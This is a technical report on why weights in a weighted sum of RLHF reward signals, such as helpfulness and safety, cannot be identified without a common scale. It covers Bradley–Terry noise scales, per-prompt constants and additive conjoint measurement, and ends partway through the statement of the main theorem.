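# Identifying Criteria Weights When Reward Signals Share No Common Scale

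## The problem: weights on scores that can be rescaled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as a formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also covers tasks where a program can check the answer. A language model today may therefore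 learn from both a reward model's scores and scores computed by a simple rule.

One number is rarely enough. Developers want responses that are helpful, safe, correct and properly formatted, and these wishes can conflict. Call each such respect a criterion, and call a numerical score for one criterion a reward signal. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, describe the prevailing way of combining reward signals as a weighted sum whose weights stay fixed throughout training:

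total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same method for RLHF with several reward models, under the name linear scalarization.

A weight multiplies a score, and the score's unit was either chosen by someone or produced by training, so the weight alone doesn't show how much a criterion matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises starting with weights of 2.0 for safety, 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, and gives safety double weight because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. That view of harm is sensible, but whether a weight of 2.0 reflects it depends on the units of the scores.

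In a tool-calling task that He and colleagues use, the format signal is 0 or 1 and the correctness signal runs from −3 to 3. With both weights set to 1, going from the worst score to the best adds 1 to the total for format and 6 for correctness. If correctness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its weight has to be 6 to keep the same differences between totals. The question of whether correctness is as important as format or six times as important has no answer until someone says what a unit of each score is worth.

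Engineers face the same problem when they combine safety, emissions and delay into one cost. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wolfert, 2026) gives the example of a price of 100 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide. Measuring emissions in kilograms reduces the coefficient to 0.10 without changing the value placed on carbon. Wolfert argues that the trade-offs in a weighted score depend jointly on the weights and on how people build the scores, and that a shared numerical range, such as 0 to 100, does not make the criteria comparable.

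### Rescalings, value functions and identifiability

What can be inferred from a set of scores depends on which rescalings leave their information unchanged. A monotone transformation is any strictly increasing rescaling. It need only preserve the order of the scores, so 1, 2, 3 may become 1, 2, 10. An affine transformation is a monotone transformation that multiplies each score by a positive number and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It also preserves the ratios of the gaps between scores, so 1, 2, 3 may become 15, 25, 35 but not 1, 2, 10.

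Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the observation that any monotone transformation of a reward model preserves its preference ranking. Someone who trusts a reward model only for its ranking therefore has no reason to prefer its raw output to, say, the exponential of that output. (Reward models usually do carry somewhat more than a ranking, because developers commonly fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores.)

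Decision analysts split the judging of an option into two stages, and the split is useful here. Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models*, write the overall score of an option x, with levels x₁, …, xₙ on its n criteria, as

F(x) = A(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

Each uᵢ is a value function that converts the raw level on one criterion into a value. The aggregation A combines these values into one score, most simply as a weighted sum. In the paper's running example, a buyer compares houses, and one criterion is the distance to a large road. At 0.1 km the noise is a nuisance, 2 km is ideal and 10 km is too far, so the value function rises and then falls. A higher reward signal is supposed to be better, so its value function only rises, but it need not be a straight line. Going from a dangerous answer to a borderline one may add far more value than an equal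 increase in the signal from borderline to spotless.

An overall preference is a ranking of whole options, or a choice between them, that takes all criteria together, such as preferring one house or one response to another. It is a different kind of data from a reward signal, and the argument below depends on that difference.

Bresson and colleagues, following Rothenberg (1971), call a family of models identifiable if any two models in it that are equal as functions must also have equal parameters. In terms of data, this means that equal observable behaviour implies equal parameters, so identifiability depends on what counts as observable. Bresson and colleagues compare the overall scores themselves and require every value function to run from 0 to 1. A person who sees only which option wins observes less, so parameters that the scores would determine may remain undetermined. They also point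 out that identifiability fails if a criterion has no effect on the overall score, because its value function can then be changed without changing the model's output.

More data of the same kind does not fix a failure of identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several popular data sources leave open about a reward function even in the limit of infinite data. They also point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in its intended use. A good deal of ambiguity is therefore acceptable to a developer who only wants to rank responses, but not to one who wants to report that safety counts twice as much as helpfulness.

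### Choosing weights and recovering weights

A request for "the right weights" can mean two quite different jobs, and people often run them together.

One task is to choose the weights when a developer has a helpfulness score and a safety score for each response but no record of how anyone ranks whole responses when the two conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers starting values for this case. *ORPG* (2026) sets both weights to 1 after calibrating the helpfulness and harmlessness scores and dividing them by a shared scale. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) takes the weights as an input, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, "encoding the user's trade-off". This is mathematically sound, but the user's trade-off has to come from somewhere other than the separate reward signals, which do not contain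 it. Even if the user supplies the list, it expresses a trade-off only relative to the units of those particular reward models.

The other job is recovering the weights that explain overall choices already made by a user, a panel of raters, or a company's policy team. The analyst has to estimate these weights and can get them wrong. Overall preferences constrain the estimate because they show how much of one criterion a person will give up for another, but in an additive model they still can't separate each weight from the unit of its value function.

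The two jobs are easy to confuse because both end in the same formula. A weight of 2 on the safety score may be a decision or a finding, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

*SAVeR²* (2026) is an in-between case. Its safety reward has four parts, three of them with adjustable weights, and the experiments compared ratios such as 1:1:1, 1:4:1 and 1:1:4. The lopsided ratios made training unstable, while 1:1:1 gave the best results on two safety benchmarks and became the default. This is a reasonable way to choose, because the benchmarks evaluate the finished model without relying on the separate reward signals. The result supports the claim that these weights worked for the scores as the developers had scaled them, but not that the three criteria matter equally.

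### Why order alone cannot settle the choice

If we know only how each reward signal ranks the options, a set of weights is not enough to determine which option is best. An example with three options and two signals shows this.

Suppose three options have the following scores on signals 1 and 2: A(3,1), B(2,2) and C(1,3). With equal weights of 1, every option totals 4. Changing only the 3 on signal 1 to 10 makes A win with 11. Changing only the 2 on signal 1 to 2.9 instead makes B win with 4.9, and changing only the 1 on signal 1 to 1.9 makes C win with 4.9. All three changes are monotone transformations that preserve the order on signal 1, so someone who knows only that order has no reason to prefer any of them to the original numbers.

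B's win shows that a nonlinear rescaling can produce an outright winner that no change of weights could. B lies exactly halfway between A and C on both signals, so under any weights and any affine transformations of the signals, its total is the average of theirs. B can then tie for first place but never win outright.

The example generalises to any finite set of options, any number of criteria and any positive weights. If no other option matches or beats option c on every criterion, then some strictly increasing rescalings of the signals put c alone in first place.

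To prove it, let W be the sum of the weights, let w be the smallest weight, and pick a small positive number ε. On each criterion, send c's own level and every level above it into the range from 1 − ε to 1, and send every lower level into the range from 0 to ε, keeping the order within each range. Since c is in the upper range on every criterion, its total is at least (1 − ε)W. Any other option falls below c on at least one criterion, by assumption. There it contributes at most ε times that criterion's weight, and elsewhere at most the full weight, so its total is at most W − (1 − ε)w. The option c wins whenever

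(1 − ε)W > W − (1 − ε)w

which holds for every ε smaller than w/(W + w). The set being finite, there is always a gap between c's level and the next one down, so a continuous curve can do the job and the rescaling needs no sudden jump.

Rescaling can make B win even when the weights are very unequal, such as 0.9 on signal 1 and 0.1 on signal 2. On the original numbers, A wins with 2.8, against 2.0 for B and 1.2 for C. The bound on ε is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so ε = 0.05 is small enough. The rescaling then maps level 1 to 0, level 2 to 0.95 and level 3 to 1 on both signals. B now totals 0.95, A 0.9 and C 0.1, so A loses even though it is the best option on signal 1, which has nine times the weight of signal 2.

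Economists have closely related results about people rather than criteria. Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, considers a planner who knows how each person ranks a finite set of policies but not how strong those preferences are. If no lottery over the policies is sure to be better than a given lottery, then there are utilities that fit the rankings, and positive weights, for which the given lottery maximises the weighted sum. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, state the theorem without weights. The two versions are equivalent because multiplying a utility function by a positive weight gives another utility function that fits the same ranking. It follows that every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, maximises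 the unweighted sum for some choice of utilities.

Order alone still rules some things out. An option that another one beats on some criterion and at least matches on the rest can never come first. Some complete rankings are impossible too. Echenique and colleagues give a case with six options, which three criteria would rank as follows, best first:

- a, x, b, y, c, z
- b, z, c, x, a, y
- c, y, a, z, b, x

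On each criterion, options a, b and c take first, third and fifth place in some order, and x, y and z take second, fourth and sixth. The totals of a, b and c therefore add up to more than those of x, y and z under any rescaling and any positive weights. This means no rescaling can rank x, y and z all above a, b and c, although any one of the six can come first. Fishburn characterised exactly which orders can arise from such sums in 1969. These restrictions limit the overall order, but they never determine which of two options ranks higher when each is better than the other on some criterion, which is the only case where weights are needed.

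Familiar scales also provide examples of such rescalings. Wang and colleagues compare two responses, P and Q, on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. P has a 0.9 chance of beating a reference response on each property, while Q has a 0.45 chance on the first and a 0.99 chance on the second. The table adds up the two scores with equal weights on three scales, each a monotone transformation of the others. Wang and colleagues use log-odds and log-probability, and this report adds plain odds.

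| Scale for both signals | Total for P | Total for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (the usual reward-model scale) | 4.39 | 4.39 | tie |
| Log-probability | −0.21 | −0.81 | P |
| Odds | 18 | 99.8 | Q |

Wang and colleagues argue for the log-probability because they think a response should be good on both properties at once. That may well be the right aim, but it is an extra assumption about what the developers want, and it does not follow from how each signal ranks responses.

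### Rescaling the total and rescaling the inputs

The rescalings discussed so far apply to the separate signals before they are added. Rescaling the total with any strictly increasing function φ does not change the ranking. If T(x) is the total for option x, φ(T(x)) puts the options in the same order as T(x), so an analyst can rank them without knowing the right φ. Wolfert gives the simplest case: converting a total cost from euros to dollars multiplies it by the exchange rate, and the cheapest design stays the cheapest.

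Training depends on the size of the gaps in T as well as their order. In the standard set-up, the language model maximises its expected total minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(T/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues take two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Raw log-odds and log-probabilities rank these responses the same way. With γ = 1, however, training on raw log-odds shifts the relative probability towards the better response by a factor of about 10, while training on log-probabilities shifts it by a factor of 1.01.

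An unknown rescaling of the inputs does damage even when the ranking is all that matters. Hold the weights fixed and rescale the signals, and the winner can change, as it did for A, B and C. There is a second effect, which bears on recovery. Rescale the value functions and adjust the weights to compensate, and nothing changes at all. For any positive weight w′ᵢ that someone might prefer to wᵢ,

wᵢuᵢ = w′ᵢ × (wᵢ/w′ᵢ)uᵢ

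and the bracketed factor only stretches the value function, which is an affine transformation and a mild one. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the scores of A, B and C give the same totals as weights of 0.9 and 0.1, once signal 1 is multiplied by 5/9 and signal 2 by 5. Two analysts could report those two pairs of weights for the same rater, agree on every choice the rater will ever make, and have no data of that kind to settle which of them is right. To separate the weights from the value functions they would need a common scale, on which equal gaps in value mean the same on every criterion, and they would have to say where that scale came from.

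## Step one: find out what each reward signal fixes

Each reward signal needs its own scale before two signals can share one, and how fully that scale is defined depends on the question the annotators answered. For example, three safety models might all produce scores between −4 and 4, but those scores support different kinds of conclusions if one model learned from comparisons, another from dollar amounts and the third from choices under risk.

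Suppose an annotator always picks the safer of two responses. With enough pairs, the choices reveal the complete order of the responses by safety and nothing else. If a score fits the choices, every strictly increasing transformation of it fits them equally well. An analyst can compare two gaps in safety only when one lies inside the other, in which case the outer gap is larger. For example, the gap between the worst response and the best is larger than the gap between the worst and the middle one, but the middle one could be close to either end.

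### Lotteries and judgements of strength

Choices under risk can place the middle response. Take responses A, B and C, from safest to least safe, and offer the annotator either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose the annotator maximises expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and is indifferent at p = 0.8. Then

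u(B) = 0.8 u(A) + 0.2 u(C)

so the step from C to B is four times the step from B to A. Only affine transformations keep that ratio. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the general result: if a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies certain axioms, the utility function in the expected-utility formula is unique up to an affine transformation.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, follow Luce and Raiffa (1957) in arguing that the axioms concern attitudes to risk, so the utilities show how a person gambles, and that reading the gaps between them as strength of preference requires further axioms. Our annotator may demand an 80% chance of A out of caution, without thinking that B is nearly as good as A. That gap may still be the right one to use for training, since training maximises an expected score.

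The other route is to ask directly whether the improvement from x to w is larger than the improvement from y to z. Suppes and Winet suggested in 1955 that choices could answer this. For example, someone who owns a toaster and a waxer could choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such choices, unlike lotteries or choice frequencies, can be interpreted as showing preference strength. The answers fix utility up to an affine transformation if the options are rich enough. With only three levels, the judgement that the upper gap is larger than the lower one fits both 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 10, and no affine transformation turns one scale into the other.

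Asking for amounts of money makes the question more precise. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five annotators say how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 combinations of a prompt and two responses. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per item than a plain comparison. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, a $5 difference is worth five times as much as a $1 difference, on any prompt.

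Dollar amounts could even supply a common scale for gaps across criteria if the same people priced improvements in helpfulness and in safety separately. Whitfill and Slocum asked about whole responses instead. They also suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make annotators comparable, but doing this separately for each criterion would remove the common unit.

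### The unit of a Bradley–Terry score

Most reward models learn from ordinary comparisons, in which annotators disagree and make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model turns the frequencies of their choices into gaps. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, with scores r, the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing y₁, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The log-odds of choosing y₁ equal the gap, so if the model is right, enough comparisons fix every gap between responses to the same prompt. This looks like more than lotteries provide, because no multiplier seems to be left undetermined.

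The multiplier has gone into the unit. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal error, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a standard logistic distribution, and "standard" means that its spread is set to 1. Write v for the true value and b for the actual spread, and the chance becomes

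P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[v(x, y₁) − v(x, y₂)]/b))

The learned gap is the true gap divided by b. Doubling both v and b changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can separate v from b. In *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note on the same formula in economics, Bierlaire explains that analysts commonly set the scale parameter (here 1/b) to 1, but warns that the parameter still exists.

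This rarely matters with one signal, but with two it changes the trade-off. Suppose two responses differ by a true gap of 1 on each of two criteria, with b = 1 on the first and b = 0.5 on the second. Annotators choose the better response 73% of the time on the first criterion and 88% of the time on the second, and the learned gaps are 1 and 2. If a developer adds the signals with equal weights, a gain of two true units on the first criterion offsets a loss of one on the second. To trade them one for one, the developer would need weights of 1 and 0.5. The example assumes that a true gap of 1 means the same on both criteria, which neither set of comparisons could confirm.

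In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, the noise comes from differences between annotators, so clearer guidelines could reduce it. If a company rewrites its safety guidelines and its annotators start to agree more, the learned gaps between safety scores widen, even if the average opinion of every response stays the same. The same weight on safety then has more influence than it did before.

Measuring the noise on each criterion and dividing it out would help, but agreement rates can't do this because they depend on v and b only through their ratio. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) models choices in which the noise changes with the time a person has to decide while the utility function stays the same. Because all the choices share that utility function, the noise levels are unique up to one common factor, so their ratios are identifiable. Helpfulness and safety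 have no utility function in common, so the ratio of their noise levels can't be identified this way.

The same problem arises with noisy choices between lotteries. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) separates a chooser's sensitivity from the utilities by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. This convention is harmless with one criterion, but with two it gives both utility ranges the same length without any evidence that they matter equally.

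Reducing the noise to zero doesn't help either, because every probability then becomes 0 or 1 and only the order remains, as Bierlaire's limiting case shows. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons with this kind of noise reveal more about rewards than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how large a gap is. They add that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

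Whitfill and Slocum object to inferring importance from choice frequencies. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct health information to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same gap in reward. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the network has to estimate the frequency from similar cases. In Whitfill and Slocum's tests, a model trained on dollar amounts predicted new dollar amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Some advantage was expected because the first model was trained on the kind of answer it had to predict, but the result shows that the amounts contain information that the plain choices did not supply.

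### A separate constant for every prompt

The formula contains only score differences between responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues note that adding any function C(x) of the prompt to the score therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged. The network has to output some constant for each prompt, but within-prompt comparisons don't determine it, so a safety score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first response is safer.

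The constant doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the responses to a prompt, because it adds the same amount to each total. It may change the ranking under other aggregations. Suppose a developer judges each response by the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores, which are (1, 3) for response P and (2, 0) for response Q. P wins by 1 to 0. Adding 3 to both safety scores gives (1, 6) and (2, 3), and Q wins by 2 to 1. Wang and colleagues warn that any non-linear transformation of a single score is also sensitive to C(x), so they subtract the score of a reference response before applying their log-sigmoid transformation.

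Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores show only relative quality, which makes it hard to set a cutoff for acceptable responses. It collects labels of good, normal or bad for some responses and ties ranges of the score to them. Comparing responses to different prompts can also link the constants, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid it. If such comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant remains for the whole signal, but annotators then have to make sense of questions such as whether a recipe is more helpful than a legal summary.

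### If the logistic form is wrong or unknown

The same preference frequencies give different reward gaps when errors are assumed to be Gaussian rather than logistic. If annotators prefer one response to its rival 90% of the time and another to its rival 99% of the time, the second gap is 2.1 times the first under the logistic distribution and 1.8 times under the Gaussian. Ratios of gaps therefore depend partly on the error distribution, which developers usually choose for convenience.

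Data can test that choice, because gaps have to add up. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, they should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time under the logistic form and 99.5% under the Gaussian. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this to drop the assumption altogether. He lets the chance of a choice be any unknown increasing function of the gap, the same function for all prompts. Suppose two reward functions both fit the data, and an increasing function m converts the gaps of one into the gaps of the other. For three responses with successive gaps s and t,

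m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t)

If the comparisons contain enough such triples, with gaps of enough different sizes, m must be multiplication by a constant. The reward is then fixed up to one positive multiplier and an additive constant for each prompt. Ratios of gaps can therefore be identified without assuming the logistic form, provided the data contain this variety of triples and the noise depends only on the gap.

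Kallus also shows why the unknown multiplier doesn't matter when there is only one signal. If a developer limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, the trained model is the same whatever the multiplier is. With two signals there are two unknown multipliers but still only one limit, so the trade-off rate still depends on the ratio of the multipliers.

Some choices cannot be modeled as a function of gaps. Baccelli and Mongin recount an example that the statistician Leonard Savage put to Luce. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle, but he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time, the logistic form implies that he should choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one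 only 60% of the time. The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike, and two responses that differ by one spelling mistake are easy to compare for the same reason.

People may also be judging something other than what the model assumes. In tasks with many steps, developers usually assume that annotators compare the total reward in two clips of behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that people's answers fit regret better, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best available one. If so, a model that assumes total reward can learn the wrong reward function, including the wrong gaps between rewards. In the paper's experiments, training people to follow a given rule brought their answers close to it, but people trained on one of the rules no longer followed it in a follow-up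 with a new task. For single responses from a language model, the two assumptions largely coincide.

### When the order is enough

This may not matter if the score only has to rank responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it gives the higher score to whichever of two responses has the higher true reward. The learned score is then an increasing function of the true reward, which is enough for picking the best of several generated responses. They assume only that annotators' accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap in true reward grows, whatever the shape of the curve. They prove that a model that agrees with such annotators often enough will also mostly agree with the true order. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win its comparison can therefore replace the Bradley–Terry model. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) takes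 a similar approach in reinforcement learning and estimates only the sign of a difference in reward.

The argument holds when the system uses one signal to pick one response. It doesn't justify adding two signals, because two scores can each rank the options correctly while their sum puts almost any undominated option first. It also fails for one signal when the system can't be certain which outcome its choice will produce.

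Skalse and colleagues study this for agents that act over many steps. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less. Some changes to the rewards never change which policy is best. Potential shaping, for instance, adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a full run the bonuses cancel, except for an amount that depends on the starting state. That amount is the counterpart of the constant for each prompt.

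Their results for different kinds of data follow the same pattern as those for single responses. Choices between lotteries over full runs fix the returns up to an affine transformation. Noisy comparisons of full runs fix them up to an additive constant if the analyst already knows the noise level. Either kind of data is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Finding a policy that deliberately keeps some randomness also requires knowing the scale of the rewards, because multiplying them all by a number greater than one makes the policy less random.

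Error-free comparisons between outcomes may not even determine the best policy, because the order of the outcomes doesn't determine which action has the higher average value. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed outcome worth 1 and a gamble with equal chances of outcomes worth 0 and 3. The gamble is better, since it is worth 1.5 on average. Now raise the value of the guaranteed outcome from 1 to 2. Every comparison between outcomes comes out as before, but the guaranteed outcome is now better than the gamble.

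Training a language model involves averages too, because one update changes the responses to many prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another improves spelling and style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only these wins and losses can always find the most preferred model. Conflicts between prompts are common in practice. When they trained a model on plain comparisons and tracked 100 validation examples, the loss was higher than at the start on 27% of them.

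The table sets out what an analyst may conclude about one signal from each kind of data, if the assumptions behind it hold.

| Kind of data on one criterion | Rescalings still allowed | What one may say about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons | Any strictly increasing one | Only that a gap exceeds any gap inside it |
| Choices between lotteries | Affine | Ratios of gaps, as they bear on risk |
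| Judgements of preference strength, many options | Affine | Ratios of gaps, as strength of preference |
| Willingness to pay for a better response to the same prompt | A constant for each prompt | Size in money, comparable across criteria if the same people price both |
| Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, same prompt | A constant for each prompt | Size in units of that criterion's noise |
| Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, comparisons linking all prompts | One constant | The same, also between prompts |
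| Noisy comparisons, unknown form, rich data | One positive multiplier and a constant for each prompt | Ratios of gaps |

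## Recovering additive value functions, and why the weights stay free

Most of the data considered so far concerned one criterion at a time. Now suppose that a rater ranks whole responses, trading helpfulness against safety, while the analyst knows each reward signal only up to a monotone transformation. Write vᵢ for the value function on criterion i with its weight already multiplied in, so that vᵢ = wᵢuᵢ. Under an additive model, the rater finds x at least as good as y exactly when

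v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ)

Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of when such functions exist and how far the ranking determines them. Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published another in 1964, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave the theory a full treatment in 1971. Their results show that a ranking of whole options alone is enough to measure the gaps on every criterion, but not to determine the weights.

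### Measuring one criterion with another

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, introduce the method by comparing it with measuring length. We can measure a long object by laying copies of a short rod end to end beside it and counting them. Improvements in helpfulness can't be laid end to end, but a fixed loss of safety can serve as the unit if the rater can say which improvements in helpfulness exactly make up for it.

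Let the first number be the helpfulness signal and the second the safety signal, and write ~ for indifference. Suppose the rater judges that

- (2, 0) ~ (1, 1)
- (4, 0) ~ (2, 1)
- (8, 0) ~ (4, 1)

In the additive model the first line means v₁(2) + v₂(0) = v₁(1) + v₂(1), or

v₁(2) − v₁(1) = v₂(1) − v₂(0)

The other two lines have v₁(4) − v₁(2) and v₁(8) − v₁(4) on the left and the same right side, so the steps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 are equal in value. Such levels form a standard sequence, which Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare to the centimetre marks on a ruler. If we set v₁(1) to 0 and call one step a unit, the four levels have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so v₁ at those levels is the base-2 logarithm of the signal.

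v₁ could still follow any increasing curve between the marks. To find the middle of the first step, the analyst looks for a helpfulness level h and a safety level m such that (h, 0) ~ (1, m) and (2, 0) ~ (h, m). Both v₁(h) − v₁(1) and v₁(2) − v₁(h) then equal v₂(m) − v₂(0), so h lies halfway in value between 1 and 2. If v₁ is logarithmic throughout, h is about 1.41. Repeating this makes the marks as closely spaced as the analyst wants. The analyst can also reverse the roles and use the helpfulness step from 1 to 2 to mark off equal steps in safety.

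The result doesn't depend on the reward model's units. If a developer squares every helpfulness score, the four levels become 1, 4, 16 and 64, but the rater is still indifferent between the same pairs of responses, so the levels still get the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. These values stay the same because the analyst derives them from the rater's choices, whereas rescaling a signal can change which response wins under a weighted sum of raw scores.

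### When an additive model exists

A rater's preferences may not fit any additive model. Such a model requires at least that the ranking be complete and transitive and that it satisfy independence. Independence means that if two options have the same level on some criteria, that shared level does not affect which option the rater prefers. Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a violation is a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Similarly, a more detailed answer may be better when the request is harmless but worse when the details make a dangerous plan easier to carry out. Many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of criteria, though criteria can also interact.

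Independence is a stronger condition than preferring more of each criterion. Suppose a rater scores responses by helpfulness × accuracy + style, so that raising any one of the three raises the score. Two responses are equally accurate, but the first has helpfulness 2 and style 1, while the second has helpfulness 1 and style 2.5. If their accuracy is 1, the second scores higher, 3.5 to 3. If their accuracy is 3, the first scores higher, 7 to 5.5. Independence fails because changing the accuracy they share reverses the rater's preference.

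With only two criteria this can't happen, and independence is correspondingly weaker. It isn't enough for an additive model. The following overall scores rise along every row and down every column, so the ranking they produce satisfies independence:

| | Safety 0 | Safety 1 | Safety 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Helpfulness 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Helpfulness 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In an additive model, the tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1) means that the first step on each criterion has the same value. The tie among (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) means that the second steps have that value too. (2, 1) and (1, 2) would therefore both be worth three steps, but this rater prefers (1, 2).

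The Thomsen condition excludes such cases by requiring that if (a, s) ~ (b, t) and (b, r) ~ (c, s), then (a, r) ~ (c, t). Every additive model satisfies it, since adding the two equations and cancelling v₁(b) and v₂(s) gives the conclusion. The table violates it when a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1 on helpfulness, and s = 0, t = 2 and r = 1 on safety, because both premises hold but the conclusion does not.

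*The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) also gives an alternative condition, triple cancellation, which works with preferences as well as ties. Suppose the helpfulness gap from b up to a is at most as valuable as some safety gap, and the helpfulness gap from d up to c is at least as valuable as the same safety gap. Then the gap from d to c can make up for any safety loss that the gap from b to a can. If preferences are continuous, triple cancellation can replace both independence and the Thomsen condition.

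With three or more criteria that affect preferences, independence alone is enough, because the third criterion can link the other two. Suppose the analyst has found equal first steps on three criteria, so that (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0) ~ (0, 0, 1), and has placed level 2 on the first two so that (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0) ~ (0, 2, 0). The troublesome comparison is now between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and it can be settled as follows:

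1. Since (0, 1, 0) ~ (0, 0, 1), independence allows the shared level on criterion 1 to rise to 1, which gives (1, 1, 0) ~ (1, 0, 1).
2. So (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 0, 1). Both options have level 0 on criterion 2, and raising it to 1 in both gives (2, 1, 0) ~ (1, 1, 1).
3. The same argument with criteria 1 and 2 exchanged gives (1, 2, 0) ~ (1, 1, 1).

Both options tie with (1, 1, 1), so they tie with each other.

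Two more conditions ensure that standard sequences can be used to measure value. Restricted solvability means that if one level of a criterion makes an option better than x, and another level makes it worse than x, then some level in between makes it exactly as good as x. This doesn't require that every loss can be compensated. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a firm may refuse to enter the cocaine trade at any profit without violating the condition. But a rater who lets the slightest difference in safety outweigh every difference in helpfulness violates it. Such a rater never treats a gain on one criterion as exact compensation for a loss on the other, so no standard sequence can be built.

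The Archimedean condition requires that a standard sequence, which is a series of equal steps in value, be finite if it stays between two fixed levels.

A signal that is always 0 or 1, such as a format check, will usually fail solvability, but not every criterion has to satisfy it. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that, with three or more criteria, two solvable ones are enough if both independence and the Thomsen condition hold, but three are necessary with independence alone. A developer with fine-grained helpfulness and safety signals and a binary format signal would therefore need the Thomsen condition to hold for helpfulness and safety.

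Wakker warns against taking too lightly assumptions that may look technical, such as solvability and the Archimedean condition. He gives an example in which the observations contradict a set of conditions jointly but none of them separately.

### What the ranking determines

Bouyssou and Pirlot state the main theorem for a ranking of every combination of levels on the n criteria, assuming that restricted solvability holds on each criterion. If there are two criteria and both affect preferences, an additive model exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition. If at least three criteria affect preferences, the Thomsen condition can be dropped.

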